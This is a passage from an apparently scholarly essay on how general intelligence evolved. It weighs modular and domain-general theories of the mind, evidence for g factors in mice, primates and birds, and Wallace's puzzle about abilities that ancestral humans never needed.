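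These arguments are strong against a completely blank mind but much weaker against a general mechanism that works alongside inherited goals and biases. Hunger, disgust and affection for relatives could each give a single planning process a different standard of success. Learned knowledge can also narrow the options, as when a forager finds that a valley has no food and stops considering it.

Egeland (2022), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, thinks that defenders of massive modularity no longer seem to have the upper hand. He notes that one general mechanism could produce different solutions if specialised systems, such as vision, fed it different information. He also cites the g factor, but Thomson pointed out that g need not come from a single general ability.

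Part of the dispute is about what "module" means. Fodor's modules are typically fast, automatic and closed to most information held elsewhere in the mind. According to *Modularity in Cognition*, evolutionary psychologists are interested in functional specialisation, which is a broader idea. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, trace the term "module" to artificial intelligence, where it meant a program organised to perform a particular function. By that definition, even a mechanism that reasons about causes in every domain could be a module. Evidence of functional specialisation therefore doesn't establish that a mind is narrow.

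### New combinations of old parts

Cosmides and Tooby agree that humans can solve novel problems. They call the ability to solve a fixed set of problems "dedicated intelligence" and the ability to exploit temporary or local facts "improvisational intelligence." A bison finds grass using mechanisms that all bison share. A !Kung San hunter in southern Africa tips his arrows with a poison found only in the larvae of one local beetle species. Selection could not have built a mechanism for this technique, because the facts it relies on were never true across the whole human species for long enough.

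Their explanation, which they call tentative, begins with a bundle of modules that can all work on the same situation. The hunter can combine ancient categories in a new way, thinking of the beetle as a living thing, the arrow as a projectile and the antelope as prey.

The bundle also needs what they call a scope syntax, a set of procedures for keeping track of where and when information applies. "The mushrooms are edible" may be true here but dangerously false three miles away, so a forager has to remember the place along with the fact. If someone has stolen Bo's arrows, "Bo's arrows are at the camp" may be true only in Bo's mind. The belief still helps predict where Bo will look, but not where to find the arrows. The same procedures let a parent imagine a baby reaching for a knife without remembering it as something that happened.

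On this account, the third premise is false because people solve novel problems with mechanisms that evolved for recurring ones. One of those recurring problems was how to use local information without applying it where it doesn't hold.

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, object that a system for handling representations of every kind is itself domain-general. They are right that such a system has to work equally well for mushrooms, arrows and beliefs, so the bundle of modules seems to need at least one general part. The bundle account also leaves out how the hunter finds a useful combination. Twenty categories produce 1,140 possible groups of three, most of them useless for any given problem. Cosmides and Tooby use combinatorial explosion as an argument against general mechanisms, but it is therefore a problem for bundles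 of modules too.

### Does novelty itself recur?

Chiappe and MacDonald, psychologists at California State University, Long Beach, argue that our ancestors' world was persistently unpredictable. Over the past million years, Europe alternated repeatedly between dense forest and cold steppe, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. The changes were irregular, but the need to cope with change kept returning. Chiappe and MacDonald therefore reject the second premise, at least for novelty as a whole. They also loosen the first by counting any inherited system as an adaptation if it helped its owners reproduce often enough, even if no particular problem recurred.

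The main mechanism they propose is working memory, which keeps information in mind while a person uses it. Together with control of attention, it lets people pursue several subgoals and ignore distractions. People use it to pursue inherited goals. For example, a hungry child can call a parent, copy a sibling or work out a new plan, and relief from hunger signals success.

Several findings connect working memory with novel problems. One study found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between working memory and reasoning. In another, scores on a test of abstract patterns correlated at 0.77 with performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people must plan several moves ahead to move discs between pegs. Chiappe and MacDonald also cite research in which g mattered early in learning a skill but stopped mattering after enough practice, provided the task stayed much the same.

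This evidence supports their view of what working memory does today better than their view of why it evolved. A hunter following a deer through familiar country also has to keep a goal in mind and ignore distractions. Selection could have favoured working memory because ordinary life was complicated, and its usefulness in unfamiliar conditions could have been a side effect.

A class of problems can recur even if no individual problem does, so selection can build a mechanism for problems that are individually new. This answers Koenigshofer's (2017) objection, in *General Intelligence*, that the idea is contradictory because anything that happens often enough to drive selection is no longer novel. New germs, for example, keep appearing, and selection has built an immune system that can make antibodies against germs no ancestor encountered. It produces an enormous variety of antibodies and multiplies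 the ones that bind to the germ.

Koenigshofer quotes a better objection from the psychologist Lars Penke and colleagues. "Everything our ancestors never encountered" is not a coherent kind of problem, because such problems need not have anything in common. The immune system works because germs share some chemistry, and a mechanism for novel problems similarly has to exploit something that those problems share. Chiappe and MacDonald give a plausible reason why solving novel problems was useful, but that reason doesn't show what the problems have in common.

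### Kanazawa's specialised adaptation to novelty

The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa also denies the second premise, but he describes general intelligence as a specialised adaptation whose single domain is evolutionary novelty. He imagines a mostly stable ancestral world with occasional emergencies. Lightning might start a fire near the camp, a drought might destroy the usual foods, or a flood might separate someone from the band. If such emergencies were frequent and dangerous enough, he argues, selection could have favoured a mechanism for dealing with them.

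His examples are not very novel. He calls a lightning fire a nonrecurrent problem because, he says, lightning never strikes the same place twice. Koenigshofer replies that an apple falling in London is not a new kind of event just because the last one fell in Yorkshire. If the emergencies really were rare, most would have affected too few people to exert steady selection pressure.

Kanazawa's theory predicts that g should correlate with performance on evolutionarily novel problems but not on familiar ones. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes how he and three colleagues tested this with versions of a well-known card puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is an A on one side,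 there is a 3 on the other." The right choices are the cards showing A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about 10–20% of people choose both, but over 75% solve a version with a realistic setting. Cosmides and Tooby explain such differences by modules for social exchange and physical danger.

Kaufman's team gave participants 70 problems written as short stories. Some had arbitrary rules, such as serving diet soda only in purple containers. Others concerned precautions, such as wearing a wetsuit to surf in cold water, or social exchange, where one person might take a benefit without fulfilling an obligation. Participants did better on precautions and social exchange, as Cosmides and Tooby would expect. But g correlated with accuracy on all three kinds, which contradicts Kanazawa.

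The test isn't decisive, because our ancestors didn't surf in wetsuits and g measures only differences between people. But it does suggest that general and specialised processes can contribute to the same answer. Kaufman proposes that general intelligence evolved for complex and unpredictable situations, including familiar ones that simple inherited responses handled badly. Growing social groups would have produced such situations every day, so his version avoids the objection that they were too rare to drive selection.

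### Regularities in every new problem

Koenigshofer denies the second premise in a different way. He thinks that every problem has some details that are new and some abstract features that have recurred throughout evolution. He writes this as

E = I + n

where E is an event or problem, I is its recurring structure and n is its novel detail. A wound becomes infected, a river sweeps someone away, and a blow at the right angle gives a stone a sharp edge. The details have little in common, but each event involves a cause and an effect. Over many generations, selection could favour brains that expected events to have causes, even if no particular event ever happened twice.

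His main examples of recurring structure are cause, similarity and covariation (the tendency of some events to occur together). He builds on the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued that evolution had also given minds a grasp of three-dimensional space. Learning supplies the details. Indigo buntings, a species of migratory songbird, inherit a tendency to look for the point the night sky turns around, but have to learn which star is nearest to it. Which star is nearest changes over thousands of years because the Earth's axis wobbles, but the sky's rotation remains a reliable guide.

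This account identifies the structure that novel problems share, which Chiappe and MacDonald leave unspecified. It is also compatible with minimal generality, because the causal reasoning that ancestral tasks required would extend to engines and electric circuits.

Koenigshofer cites evidence that young children use patterns of covariation to infer causes. The evidence fits his theory, but children could have learned some of this from experience, since causes are everywhere. His specialised mechanisms are also hard to distinguish from general ones. He calls a mechanism for causal reasoning specialised because it responds to one feature of the world, but he admits that the feature is universal.

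He claims too much when he says his theory eliminates combinatorial explosion and solves the frame problem. Suppose a forager falls ill after a feast of 30 foods. Knowing that illness has a cause still leaves her with 30 single foods and 435 pairs to consider, as well as everything else that happened that day. She needs further knowledge, or a more specific bias such as suspicion of unfamiliar food, to shorten the list.

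A general mechanism might also evolve without selection for abstract regularities. Wheeler and Atkinson tentatively suggest that several related selection pressures acting at once could produce relatively general mechanisms. For example, a memory system that stores both routes and debts could have evolved because foragers kept needing to remember both.

### Hanson's toolbox

The economist Robin Hanson proposes that the human brain is general in the way that many single-celled organisms are. These organisms make a large variety of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, including many they don't need in their present environment. Making the extra enzymes uses energy, but it gives the organisms many ways to turn whatever food is available into the materials they need.

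A surplus can also make it easier to evolve something new. Hanson illustrates this with a circuit that has four inputs and four outputs. If the circuit has only four logic gates, most random changes to the wiring are likely to break it. With sixteen gates, many different wirings do the same job, so random changes can accumulate without harm until one produces something useful. Animals don't carry spare bones ready for new roles, and Hanson thinks skeletons adapt more slowly as a result.

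He suggests that human brains have a very large set of mental tools, many possible connections between them and some simple ways of searching for useful combinations. This denies the third premise, because if people can solve novel problems by combining many tools in many ways, no powerful general algorithm had to evolve for that purpose.

The search is also easier when many combinations are good enough. Twenty tools used in sequences of four, with repeats allowed, give 160,000 sequences. If only one sequence solves a problem, a random search will need 160,000 attempts on average. If 400 solve it, the average falls to 400.

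Hanson points to several facts about brains that fit his proposal. As people master a task, they use a smaller volume of the brain for it. After an injury, they can often recover an ability by using other regions, and some people keep much of their ability after losing half the brain. But a general learning system spread across the brain might also survive such damage. A more distinctive prediction, which nobody can yet test, is that for many jobs, one could remove 50–90% of the modules from a working computer simulation of a human brain before performance suffered too much.

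The weakest part of Hanson's proposal is the role of evolvability. A benefit to distant descendants can't easily make up for the energy that spare tools use now. The tools would probably also need an immediate benefit, such as protection against injury or help with conditions that change within a lifetime. Hanson's account also still needs a general mechanism, because the search for combinations has to work with tools from many domains.

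### Problems that lack ancestral regularities

Success at chess or algebra can't easily show which of these theories is right, because even chess involves causes, positions that resemble one another, and familiar ideas such as attack and defence. A better test would remove some of the regularities that minds could have evolved to use.

A hypothetical panel has eight switches and a lamp that lights whenever an odd number of them are up. People see photographs of the panel with the switches in random positions, but they can't touch it. No single switch predicts whether the lamp is on. If two photographs differ by one switch, the lamp is always on in one and off in the other, so judging by similarity is misleading. Yet the rule is simple enough to state in a sentence.

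Koenigshofer's theory implies that people should find this much harder than an equally short rule under which similar panels give similar results. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, some people should succeed by counting the switches, because Cosmides and Tooby list number as an evolved domain. People should get stuck on problems whose basic elements are also new, and Cosmides and Tooby believe this does happen.

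On Chiappe and MacDonald's theory, the strangeness of the rule matters less than the number of things people have to keep in mind, so people with better working memory should do better, and adding switches should make the task harder. Kanazawa would expect g to predict success with the lamp but not with ancestral problems, though Kaufman's results already count against the claim about ancestral problems. On Hanson's account, performance should be uneven, depending on which tools a person has. A programmer who has used odd-and-even checks to detect errors in data might see the answer quickly, while an equally intelligent person without that tool might never find it.

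## What do other animals show?

Humans inherited much of their brain's structure from earlier mammals, so general intelligence may have begun to evolve before humans existed. If it did, other animals should have some of it. Researchers look for it with test batteries, which are sets of tasks meant to draw on different mental abilities.

### How a test battery works

Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, gave wild Australian magpies four tasks, with mozzarella as the reward:

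- learning which of two shades of a colour marks the lid with cheese under it;
- remembering one, two and three days later which of eight wells had held cheese;
- choosing the larger of two amounts, such as three strands of cheese over two;
- watching a person hide cheese in one of eight wells and then finding it.

In the memory task, a bird's score is the number of wells it searches before it finds the cheese. Searching at random would take 4.5 wells on average. The researchers rubbed cheese inside all the wells so that smell wouldn't help, and tested each bird at least 10 metres from the rest of its group. They also recorded each bird's weight and how quickly it approached, because a hungry or bold bird might do better without being cleverer.

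If one ability contributes to every task, birds' scores on the tasks should all correlate positively. If each task depends on its own module and the modules vary independently, a bird's score on one task should not help predict its scores on the others.

Experience can make it hard to tell general minds from modular ones. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, point out that animals with equally general minds may spend their early lives mastering different skills. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. Such habits become as fast and effortless as an inherited module, so a test battery that includes tool use could make a general mind look modular.

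To look for g, researchers usually calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between animals as possible. By a common convention, they accept it as g if every task contributes positively and it explains more than 30% of the variation. That percentage is easy to misread, because it depends on the number of tasks as well as on how strongly they correlate. With k tasks and an average correlation of r, the first component explains at least

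(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation, and exactly that much if every pair of tasks correlates equally. The table shows the result for the equal case.

| Average correlation | 4 tasks | 6 tasks | 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| 0.185 | 39% | 32% | 25% |
| 0.35 | 51% | 46% | 40% |

With four unrelated tasks, the first component therefore explains 25% of the variance, and in a small sample chance will push that figure higher. In an earlier battery of four tasks in magpies, it explained 64.6%, well above that baseline, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between tasks. With twelve tasks, a first component that explained 40% would imply an average correlation of about 0.35.

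### Differences between individuals

Most of the evidence for g within a species comes from mice. The standard battery has five tasks: learning to fear a signal, learning to avoid something unpleasant, telling smells apart, and navigating two kinds of maze. In the studies that Burkart and her colleagues at the University of Zurich review, g typically explains 30–40% of the variation in mice's performance. But g does not appear in every battery. In 2003 Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice on six cognitive tasks, and the first component explained only 19.4% of the variation, although their analysis also included measures of activity and stress.

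Mice might score well on everything for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In 2006 Matzel and colleagues checked this by taking 21 further measurements from 43 mice, including running speed, balance and signs of fear. Physical ability and fear didn't explain g, but mice with high g did explore more, so perhaps they learned faster only because they investigated their surroundings more. Two later experiments count against the simplest form of this explanation. An anti-anxiety drug and early exposure to a dozen unfamiliar environments both made mice explore more, but neither improved their scores. Burkart and colleagues suggest that exploration may instead add to an animal's experience gradually over its life.

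Researchers can also mistake differences in motivation for differences in ability. Female marmosets and tamarins seemed better than males at solving problems, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for whether the males were paying attention.

The possibility that the tasks are too similar is harder to rule out. Mice that do well in several mazes may simply have a good sense of direction. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) object in *A Modular Mind?* that the tasks in mouse batteries are basically all spatial. This is a bit too strong, since the standard battery includes tasks based on smells and fear, but even those involve simple learning from reward or punishment. Tests of reasoning answer the objection better. Wass and colleagues found that g from the standard battery predicted how well mice could work out the meaning of an unfamiliar item by eliminating the ones they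 already knew. It also predicted how efficiently they searched a complicated maze.

Studies of other mammals are fewer and less consistent. In 68 border collies, a general factor explained 17% of the variation in performance on tasks that involved taking detours, following human pointing and choosing the larger amount of food. In 30 rhesus macaques, a general factor explained 48% of the variation across six tasks, and scores on it declined with age. A general factor also appeared in 22 cotton-top tamarins tested on 11 tasks.

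The results for chimpanzees conflict. Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees and found one factor for spatial tasks and another for a mixture of physical and social tasks, but no general factor (g) behind them all. Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees a shortened version of the same battery and found g. Genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in g among these animals, and scores were stable when 86 of them were retested two years later. Herrmann's team had also tested 105 young human children and found no g in them either. Since g is among the best-replicated findings in human psychology, a battery that fails to detect it in children is weak evidence that chimpanzees lack it. However, the children were only about two years old, and most research on g concerns older people.

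The striped mice of South Africa's semi-desert give a clearer negative result. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 wild adults, although not every mouse did every task. The battery measured:

- how long a mouse looked at a moving spot of green light;
- how many of four lids it pulled off to reach food;
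- how many tries it needed before it could reliably push open a door to get back to its nest;
- how accurately it learned which of two doors was unlocked, and how accurately it relearned after the researchers swapped them;
- how many failed attempts it made before going around a transparent wall to reach food.

Scores on no two tasks were significantly correlated. The first component explained 20.4% of the variation, but it would explain at least 17% even if the six scores were unrelated. The detour task didn't contribute positively to this component. Rochais and colleagues also cite studies of Indian mynas and Florida scrub-jays in which birds that were better at learning a rule were worse at learning its reversal. A general learning ability alone would not produce that pattern.

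Many of these studies are small, so their average is more informative than any one of them. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). At that correlation, an animal's score on one task accounts for only about 3% (0.185²) of the variation in scores on another. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence.

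The table shows that this result can be consistent with the 30–40% reported for mice. With six tasks, an average correlation of 0.185 produces a first component that explains 32% of the variance, which passes the usual threshold for g. Burkart's team and Poirier's therefore disagree less about the data than about what counts as general intelligence. The average correlation is a better guide than the percentage of variance because it doesn't grow when researchers use fewer tasks.

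The average probably understates how closely the underlying abilities are related, because chance affects an animal's performance and weakens the correlations between scores. If half the variation in each score were noise, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.37. That would still leave most of the variation in each ability unexplained by the others. Individual animals do seem to differ in something that affects performance on many tasks, but it explains only a modest part of why one animal does better than another at a given task.

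### Differences between species

G, the corresponding factor for species, bears more directly on evolution. In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) looked for G in decades of published experiments on 24 primate genera, which are groups of closely related species, such as the macaques.

The experiments covered nine kinds of problem. In one version of the detour problem, an animal had to work a piece of food off a bent wire, sometimes by first pushing the food away. Seven chimpanzees did better than 16 macaques on every variation. Other problems involved choosing the one string that was tied to food, using tools, or learning that the rewarded object had changed. Deaner and colleagues compared animals only when researchers had tested them in nearly identical ways, which gave them 30 rankings. They left squirrel monkeys out of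 one ranking because most never attempted the problem.

A statistical model then tested whether some genera did well across all kinds of problem or only on particular kinds. Genera differed significantly in overall performance, with great apes ahead of the other groups, and none did especially well on only one kind of problem. Burkart and colleagues report that G correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, but Amici and colleagues describe the 85% as the share of variation that G explained.

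The result is good evidence that great apes outperform other primates on a range of laboratory problems, but weaker evidence that primates have no specialised abilities. Several genera appear in only one of the 30 rankings, which is too few to tell whether they are specialists. All nine kinds of problem were also non-social. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys in social tasks but worse on physical problems, so neither group is simply more intelligent.

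In 2011, Reader and colleagues counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the variation, and it correlated with both brain size and the G that Deaner's team had found in the laboratory.

But support for G is much weaker when researchers analyse individual animals of several species together. Amici and colleagues used 17 tasks to compare 99 animals from seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. They sorted the tasks into four domains, including memory and resisting an obvious but wrong choice. The study measured G as overall differences between species, which explained 17% of the variation. A factor specific to each domain explained another 17%, and differences between individuals explained very little. Amici and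 colleagues conclude that primate minds are at least partially modular.

Burkart and colleagues treat this study as finding no evidence of G, but 17% is more than zero. They give two reasons why the figure might be an underestimate. Four of the seven species are great apes, which may have similar levels of general ability, and scores for individuals are noisier than averages for species. Each animal had only one trial on some tasks, so noise is a real possibility. The sorting of tasks into domains is also uncertain. Six domains fitted the data better than the traditional four, but Amici's team kept the four because they had no independent data to check the change.

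In a commentary on the review, Woodley of Menie and colleagues argue that tasks which are too easy or too hard can also hide G, because scores on them hardly vary. When they compared children with chimpanzees, the children's advantage was larger on tasks more closely related to g. This correlation became almost perfect as they removed the tasks on which the children's scores varied least, but by then only three tasks were left, and three points can easily fall near a line by chance.

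### Separate modules can also produce g

In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017), Shuker, Barrett and colleagues argue that this search rests on a confusion. Like Thomson in 1916, they say that a general factor doesn't show what kind of mental process produced the scores.

An invented example shows how this could happen within a species. Suppose mice have five separate modules, one for each of five tasks. Scores on the tasks would vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, except that half the mice have a parasite that lowers all five scores by 10 points. A mouse that does badly on one task is therefore more likely to be infected and to do badly on the others. Scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.2, and the first component explains 36% of the variation. The mouse studies report almost exactly these figures, but in this example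 g measures infection, and the mice have no general mental ability.

Differences between species can mislead in a similar way. Leaf-eating monkeys generally live in smaller groups, range over smaller areas and use tools less than monkeys with more varied diets. If memory for places, tool use and social skill each had a separate module, a monkey with a varied diet might need all three, while a leaf-eater could manage with weak versions of each. The three abilities would then be correlated across species because species that need more of one tend to need more of the others.

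Counting reports of behaviour adds another problem. Observers are likely to record more innovation, deception and tool use in a group of 50 monkeys than in a group of 10, even if the individual monkeys are no cleverer. This is a serious objection to relying on Reader's counts alone, but it doesn't apply to Deaner's laboratory results, and the two measures of G agree.

Burkart and colleagues reply that G should not correlate with brain size if it comes from a collection of modules, because specialised skills need little brain tissue. Shuker and colleagues offer a plausible alternative explanation for the correlation between G and brain size. Primates with sharp depth vision and skilful hands have larger visual and motor areas in the brain, and both abilities help with many laboratory tasks. The correlation could therefore arise without any general reasoning ability.

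G also correlates with self-control, which MacLean and colleagues measured separately by testing whether animals could resist reaching straight for food behind a transparent barrier. Self-control explained about two-thirds of the variation in G. Some overlap is expected, because Deaner's set of problems included detours and reversals, which also require an animal to hold back its first response. But the correlation suggests that one process contributes to several kinds of problem.

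The best answer to Shuker's objection comes from experiments that try to change g. In 2010 Light and colleagues trained mice on tasks that relied heavily on working memory, and the mice's general performance improved. The training worked less well when it demanded less selective attention, which is the ability to ignore distractions. General health, such as whether a mouse has parasites, can't easily explain the improvement, because working memory training wouldn't change it. The study had only 29 mice, but it suggests that several tasks share a mental process.

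Burkart and colleagues also argue that selection could favour g even if it emerges from many interacting processes. This is true, since selection can act on running speed even though no single organ produces it. But in arguing this, they concede Shuker's point that g need not come from one domain-general mechanism.

A more direct test would be to teach animals to solve a problem in one domain and see whether they can apply the solution in another. Burkart and colleagues proposed comparing that ability with g, but in 2017 they knew of no such comparison in rodents or primates. This test would also be a better measure of excess generality than a battery of tasks, which can show that some animals are better than others at several tasks without showing that any of them can do something their ancestors never needed.

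### Do better scorers survive and reproduce?

If selection favoured general ability, animals with more of it should have left more descendants, at least while the ability was spreading. Researchers can test this in male bowerbirds, which build elaborate structures called bowers to attract females, by counting how often each male mates. In 21 satin bowerbirds, Keagy and colleagues found that g and four of the six separate measures correlated with mating success. But three of the six measured bower-building and another measured the range of sounds a male could mimic, so the tests partly measured courtship itself. When Isden and colleagues tested 11 spotted bowerbirds on more conventional tasks, g explained 44% of the variation in scores, but neither g nor performance on any single task predicted mating success.

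Rochais and colleagues followed their striped mice from the start of the dry season in January until the breeding season in July. A mouse that dies before July can't breed that year, so survival is a reasonable stand-in for reproduction. The mice's composite scores had no detectable relationship with how long they lived. But mice that needed fewer tries to master the escape door or the detour survived longer, as did males that were better at relearning which door was open. The researchers conclude that selection favours specific abilities in this population.

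Their evidence for this is thin. They tested 24 possible relationships between the tasks and survival, including interactions with sex, age and weight. Four were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.033 and 0.045, but about one would be expected by chance. The survival analysis for the detour included only 31 mice. In the escape task, 122 of the 135 mice succeeded on the first attempt, so the result depends on the other 13.

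One of the four results also points in the opposite direction, because mice that opened more lids died sooner. Rochais and colleagues suggest that boldness helps a mouse get food from an unfamiliar device but also exposes it to danger. That is plausible, but if they're right, a better score isn't always a sign of a more useful mental ability. The researchers also don't know whether the differences are heritable, and selection can't change a population's mental abilities without heritable differences. The result for the composite score is also weak evidence against general intelligence, since these mice showed no g for selection to act on.

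The case for selection on general ability comes mostly from comparisons between species. Fernandes and colleagues found that the abilities most closely tied to G differ most between primate species and have evolved fastest. Burkart and colleagues take this as evidence that G was the main target of selection in primate intelligence, and think that species whose members learn from one another could most easily sustain G. But separate modules that evolved in response to the same changes in diet and group size could produce a similar pattern.

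A general ability could also have been useful in the past without predicting reproduction today. Burkart and colleagues suggest that the relationship between intelligence and reproduction may follow an upside-down U, in which animals do best with moderate intelligence because more would take too much energy from growth and breeding. If a population is already near the best level, cleverer animals won't have more offspring than average ones.

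Wild animals provide slightly more direct evidence for selection on specific abilities than for selection on a broader ability, but not enough to be confident. Selection on a broader ability is still a good explanation for why great apes do well on so many different problems, but nobody has yet distinguished it from selection on several abilities at once.

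## Why do humans have abilities their ancestors never needed?

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to believe that it could not have produced the human mind. He raised the problem in a review in April 1869 and explained it more fully the next year in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. He argued that selection makes an animal only a little better than its rivals, so it can develop an organ as far as a species needs but "never beyond those wants". People who lived by hunting and gathering should therefore have had brains only slightly larger than a gorilla's. This was the first clear test of minimal generality, because Wallace used the idea to predict the size of skulls.

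The prediction did not fit Wallace's evidence. On a scale where apes average 10, he put the brains of the peoples he called savages at 26 and those of Europeans at 32, and the few prehistoric skulls then known were not much smaller than modern ones. Yet he believed that foragers used little more intelligence than wolves that hunt in packs or foxes that bury spare food. He wrote that some tribes could count only to three or five, while a good mathematician might have more than a thousand times their mathematical ability with a brain at most a fifth larger. He concluded that foragers had a brain prepared in advance for civilisation, and that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution much as farmers guide the breeding of cattle.

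Wallace's description of foragers was a Victorian prejudice, although he had lived for years among the peoples of the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago. His comparison between human groups is also worthless as a measure of intellect, partly because skull size varies with body size and climate. But human brains really are about three times as large as those of other apes, and people whose ancestors never did algebra can learn it. To get from these facts to a guiding intelligence, Wallace needed three assumptions:

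- foraging took little more intelligence than an ape's life;
- the amount of intelligence that people needed did not keep rising;
- an organ that selection has shaped for one use won't be good for very different ones.

Modern explanations mostly differ in which of these they deny.

Darwin told Wallace in a letter of 14 April 1869, "I differ grievously from you", and said he saw no need for an additional cause in the case of humans. He answered publicly in *The Descent of Man*, arguing that weapons, traps, canoes and fire had made humans the dominant animal, and that these all came from observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason. He also quoted the American philosopher Chauncey Wright, who had replied to Wallace in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870). Wright suggested that even a slight command of language might take more brain power than the greatest skill at anything else. If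 he was right, our ancestors were using most of their large brains long before anyone studied philosophy.

Darwin also noticed that a useful ability can bring others with it. A hand that could chip a flint or throw a stone accurately could, with practice, make almost anything a civilised person makes. This is a good answer to Wallace's claim that human hands were also better than foragers needed. But for the mind, Darwin showed only that intelligence was useful, not that the intelligence needed to build a trap is enough to learn calculus.

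### Was foraging harder than it looks?

In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) argues that foraging itself required powerful reasoning. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved a defence, such as speed, armour or poison. Other predators need many generations to evolve a way past each defence, but humans can work out a way within a lifetime and tell others. Pinker calls this way of living by causal reasoning and cooperation the "cognitive niche", a term he borrows from Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore.

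He gives the example of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon, who find an armadillo's burrow by looking for a kind of insect that gathers at the entrance. They burn material from old termite nests to fill the burrow with smoke, then watch where the smoke rises and seal those exits. On one hunt, after digging had failed several times, a man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the surface to learn where to dig.

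The best-developed case is animal tracking. In *Tracking Science* (2013), Louis Liebenberg distinguishes two kinds. In systematic tracking, a hunter follows one sign after another, relying on what similar signs have meant before. This is often too slow on hard or rocky ground. In speculative tracking, the hunter guesses what the animal was doing, predicts where it went and looks for tracks there. If he finds none, he revises the guess. Liebenberg thinks physicists reason in the same way when they explain their observations by proposing particles or forces they can't see.

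One of his teachers, !Nam!kabe Molote, examined a wildebeest's trail from the previous evening. Trampled ground showed where it had slept. Its morning tracks ran straight, so it was probably heading somewhere in particular. Further on, he found the same animal's prints from earlier days and inferred that it usually fed there. By then it was about midday, when a wildebeest is likely to rest in the shade. He quietly followed the freshest prints and found the animal under a tree nearby.

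Trackers are good at this. In a test reported in *Tracking and the interpretation of spoor* (Stander et al., 1997), a team of Ju/'Hoan San trackers got 98% of 569 reconstructions right. According to Jewell and Alibhai (2001), the trackers also identified individual carnivores with 94% accuracy from populations of two to eleven animals. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two animals and 9% with eleven.

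But the trackers' accuracy doesn't show how they reason. Recognising a particular leopard by its footprint may be more like recognising a face than like doing physics, and Liebenberg himself classes identifying a species from its prints as simple generalisation from experience. His clearest example of a new hypothesis is one he formed himself. He found marks where a caracal, a wild cat, had pounced twice, but there were no mouse prints. The second leap had left deep impressions and covered very little ground. The next morning he realised that the cat had probably jumped straight up to catch a bird in flight, which he hadn't known caracals could do. But he had studied physics and the philosophy of science, so this example may not show how other trackers reason. In a 2026 presentation, *The CyberTracker Story*, he says it still needs to be shown that tracking uses the same reasoning as physics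 and mathematics.

Lions also catch wildebeest without needing anything like physics, so tracking doesn't show that hunting in general requires advanced reasoning. A slow primate without claws might still have needed such reasoning to hunt. Pinker cites data on how long hunting takes to learn. Men in hunter-gatherer societies don't produce as many calories as they eat until about 18, and their output peaks at 32. If output depended only on strength, it would probably peak earlier.

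This evidence is enough to reject Wallace's claim that foragers' lives made few demands on their minds, but it explains some of the abilities that puzzled him better than others. It seems that a hunter could use the ability to form and test hypotheses every week, but not the ability to prove theorems about infinite sets.

### Did the requirement keep rising?

Social competition could have given our ancestors more ability than any tool required. If people who outwit their neighbours have more children, each generation faces cleverer neighbours than the last, and selection can keep raising intelligence even though nobody gets further ahead. Antelopes, by contrast, don't get much cleverer from one generation to the next. If social competition did have this effect, Wallace missed the need for that extra ability because he compared how people hunted and sheltered but not how they dealt with one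 another.

Culture could also raise the level of ability people need. Once a group has a stock of useful techniques, children who learn them quickly do better, and their own children inherit both a larger stock and a greater aptitude for learning it. The cultural intelligence hypothesis treats this process as central to human evolution. In the version that the psychologists Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello defend, humans first evolved special skills for learning from others, rather than better reasoning about everything. These skills gave each child access to what the group already knew.

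Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues tested this in 2007 on 32 orangutans and on the chimpanzees and young children in whom they found no g factor. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes. The social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what another individual wanted or could see. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans got 59%. In the social tasks, children got about 74% right and the apes got 33–36%.

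If human minds had simply become better at everything, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test. The result is therefore good evidence that social learning develops early in humans. It is less decisive about intelligence overall. The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that a human ran the tests, so the children were learning from and communicating with their own species while the apes were not. Testing young children is also an odd way to find out what adult humans can do.

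In 2014 Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and others compared apes with children between two and four. At two, children and apes were about equal on physical problems. By four, the children were ahead on these too, while the apes had barely improved. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), a review chapter, endorses a rule of thumb that great apes can reach at most the level of a child of three and a half under normal circumstances. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this delay, because children need time to learn from others. But children's general reasoning may also just take longer to mature, so the delay doesn't show which explanation is right.

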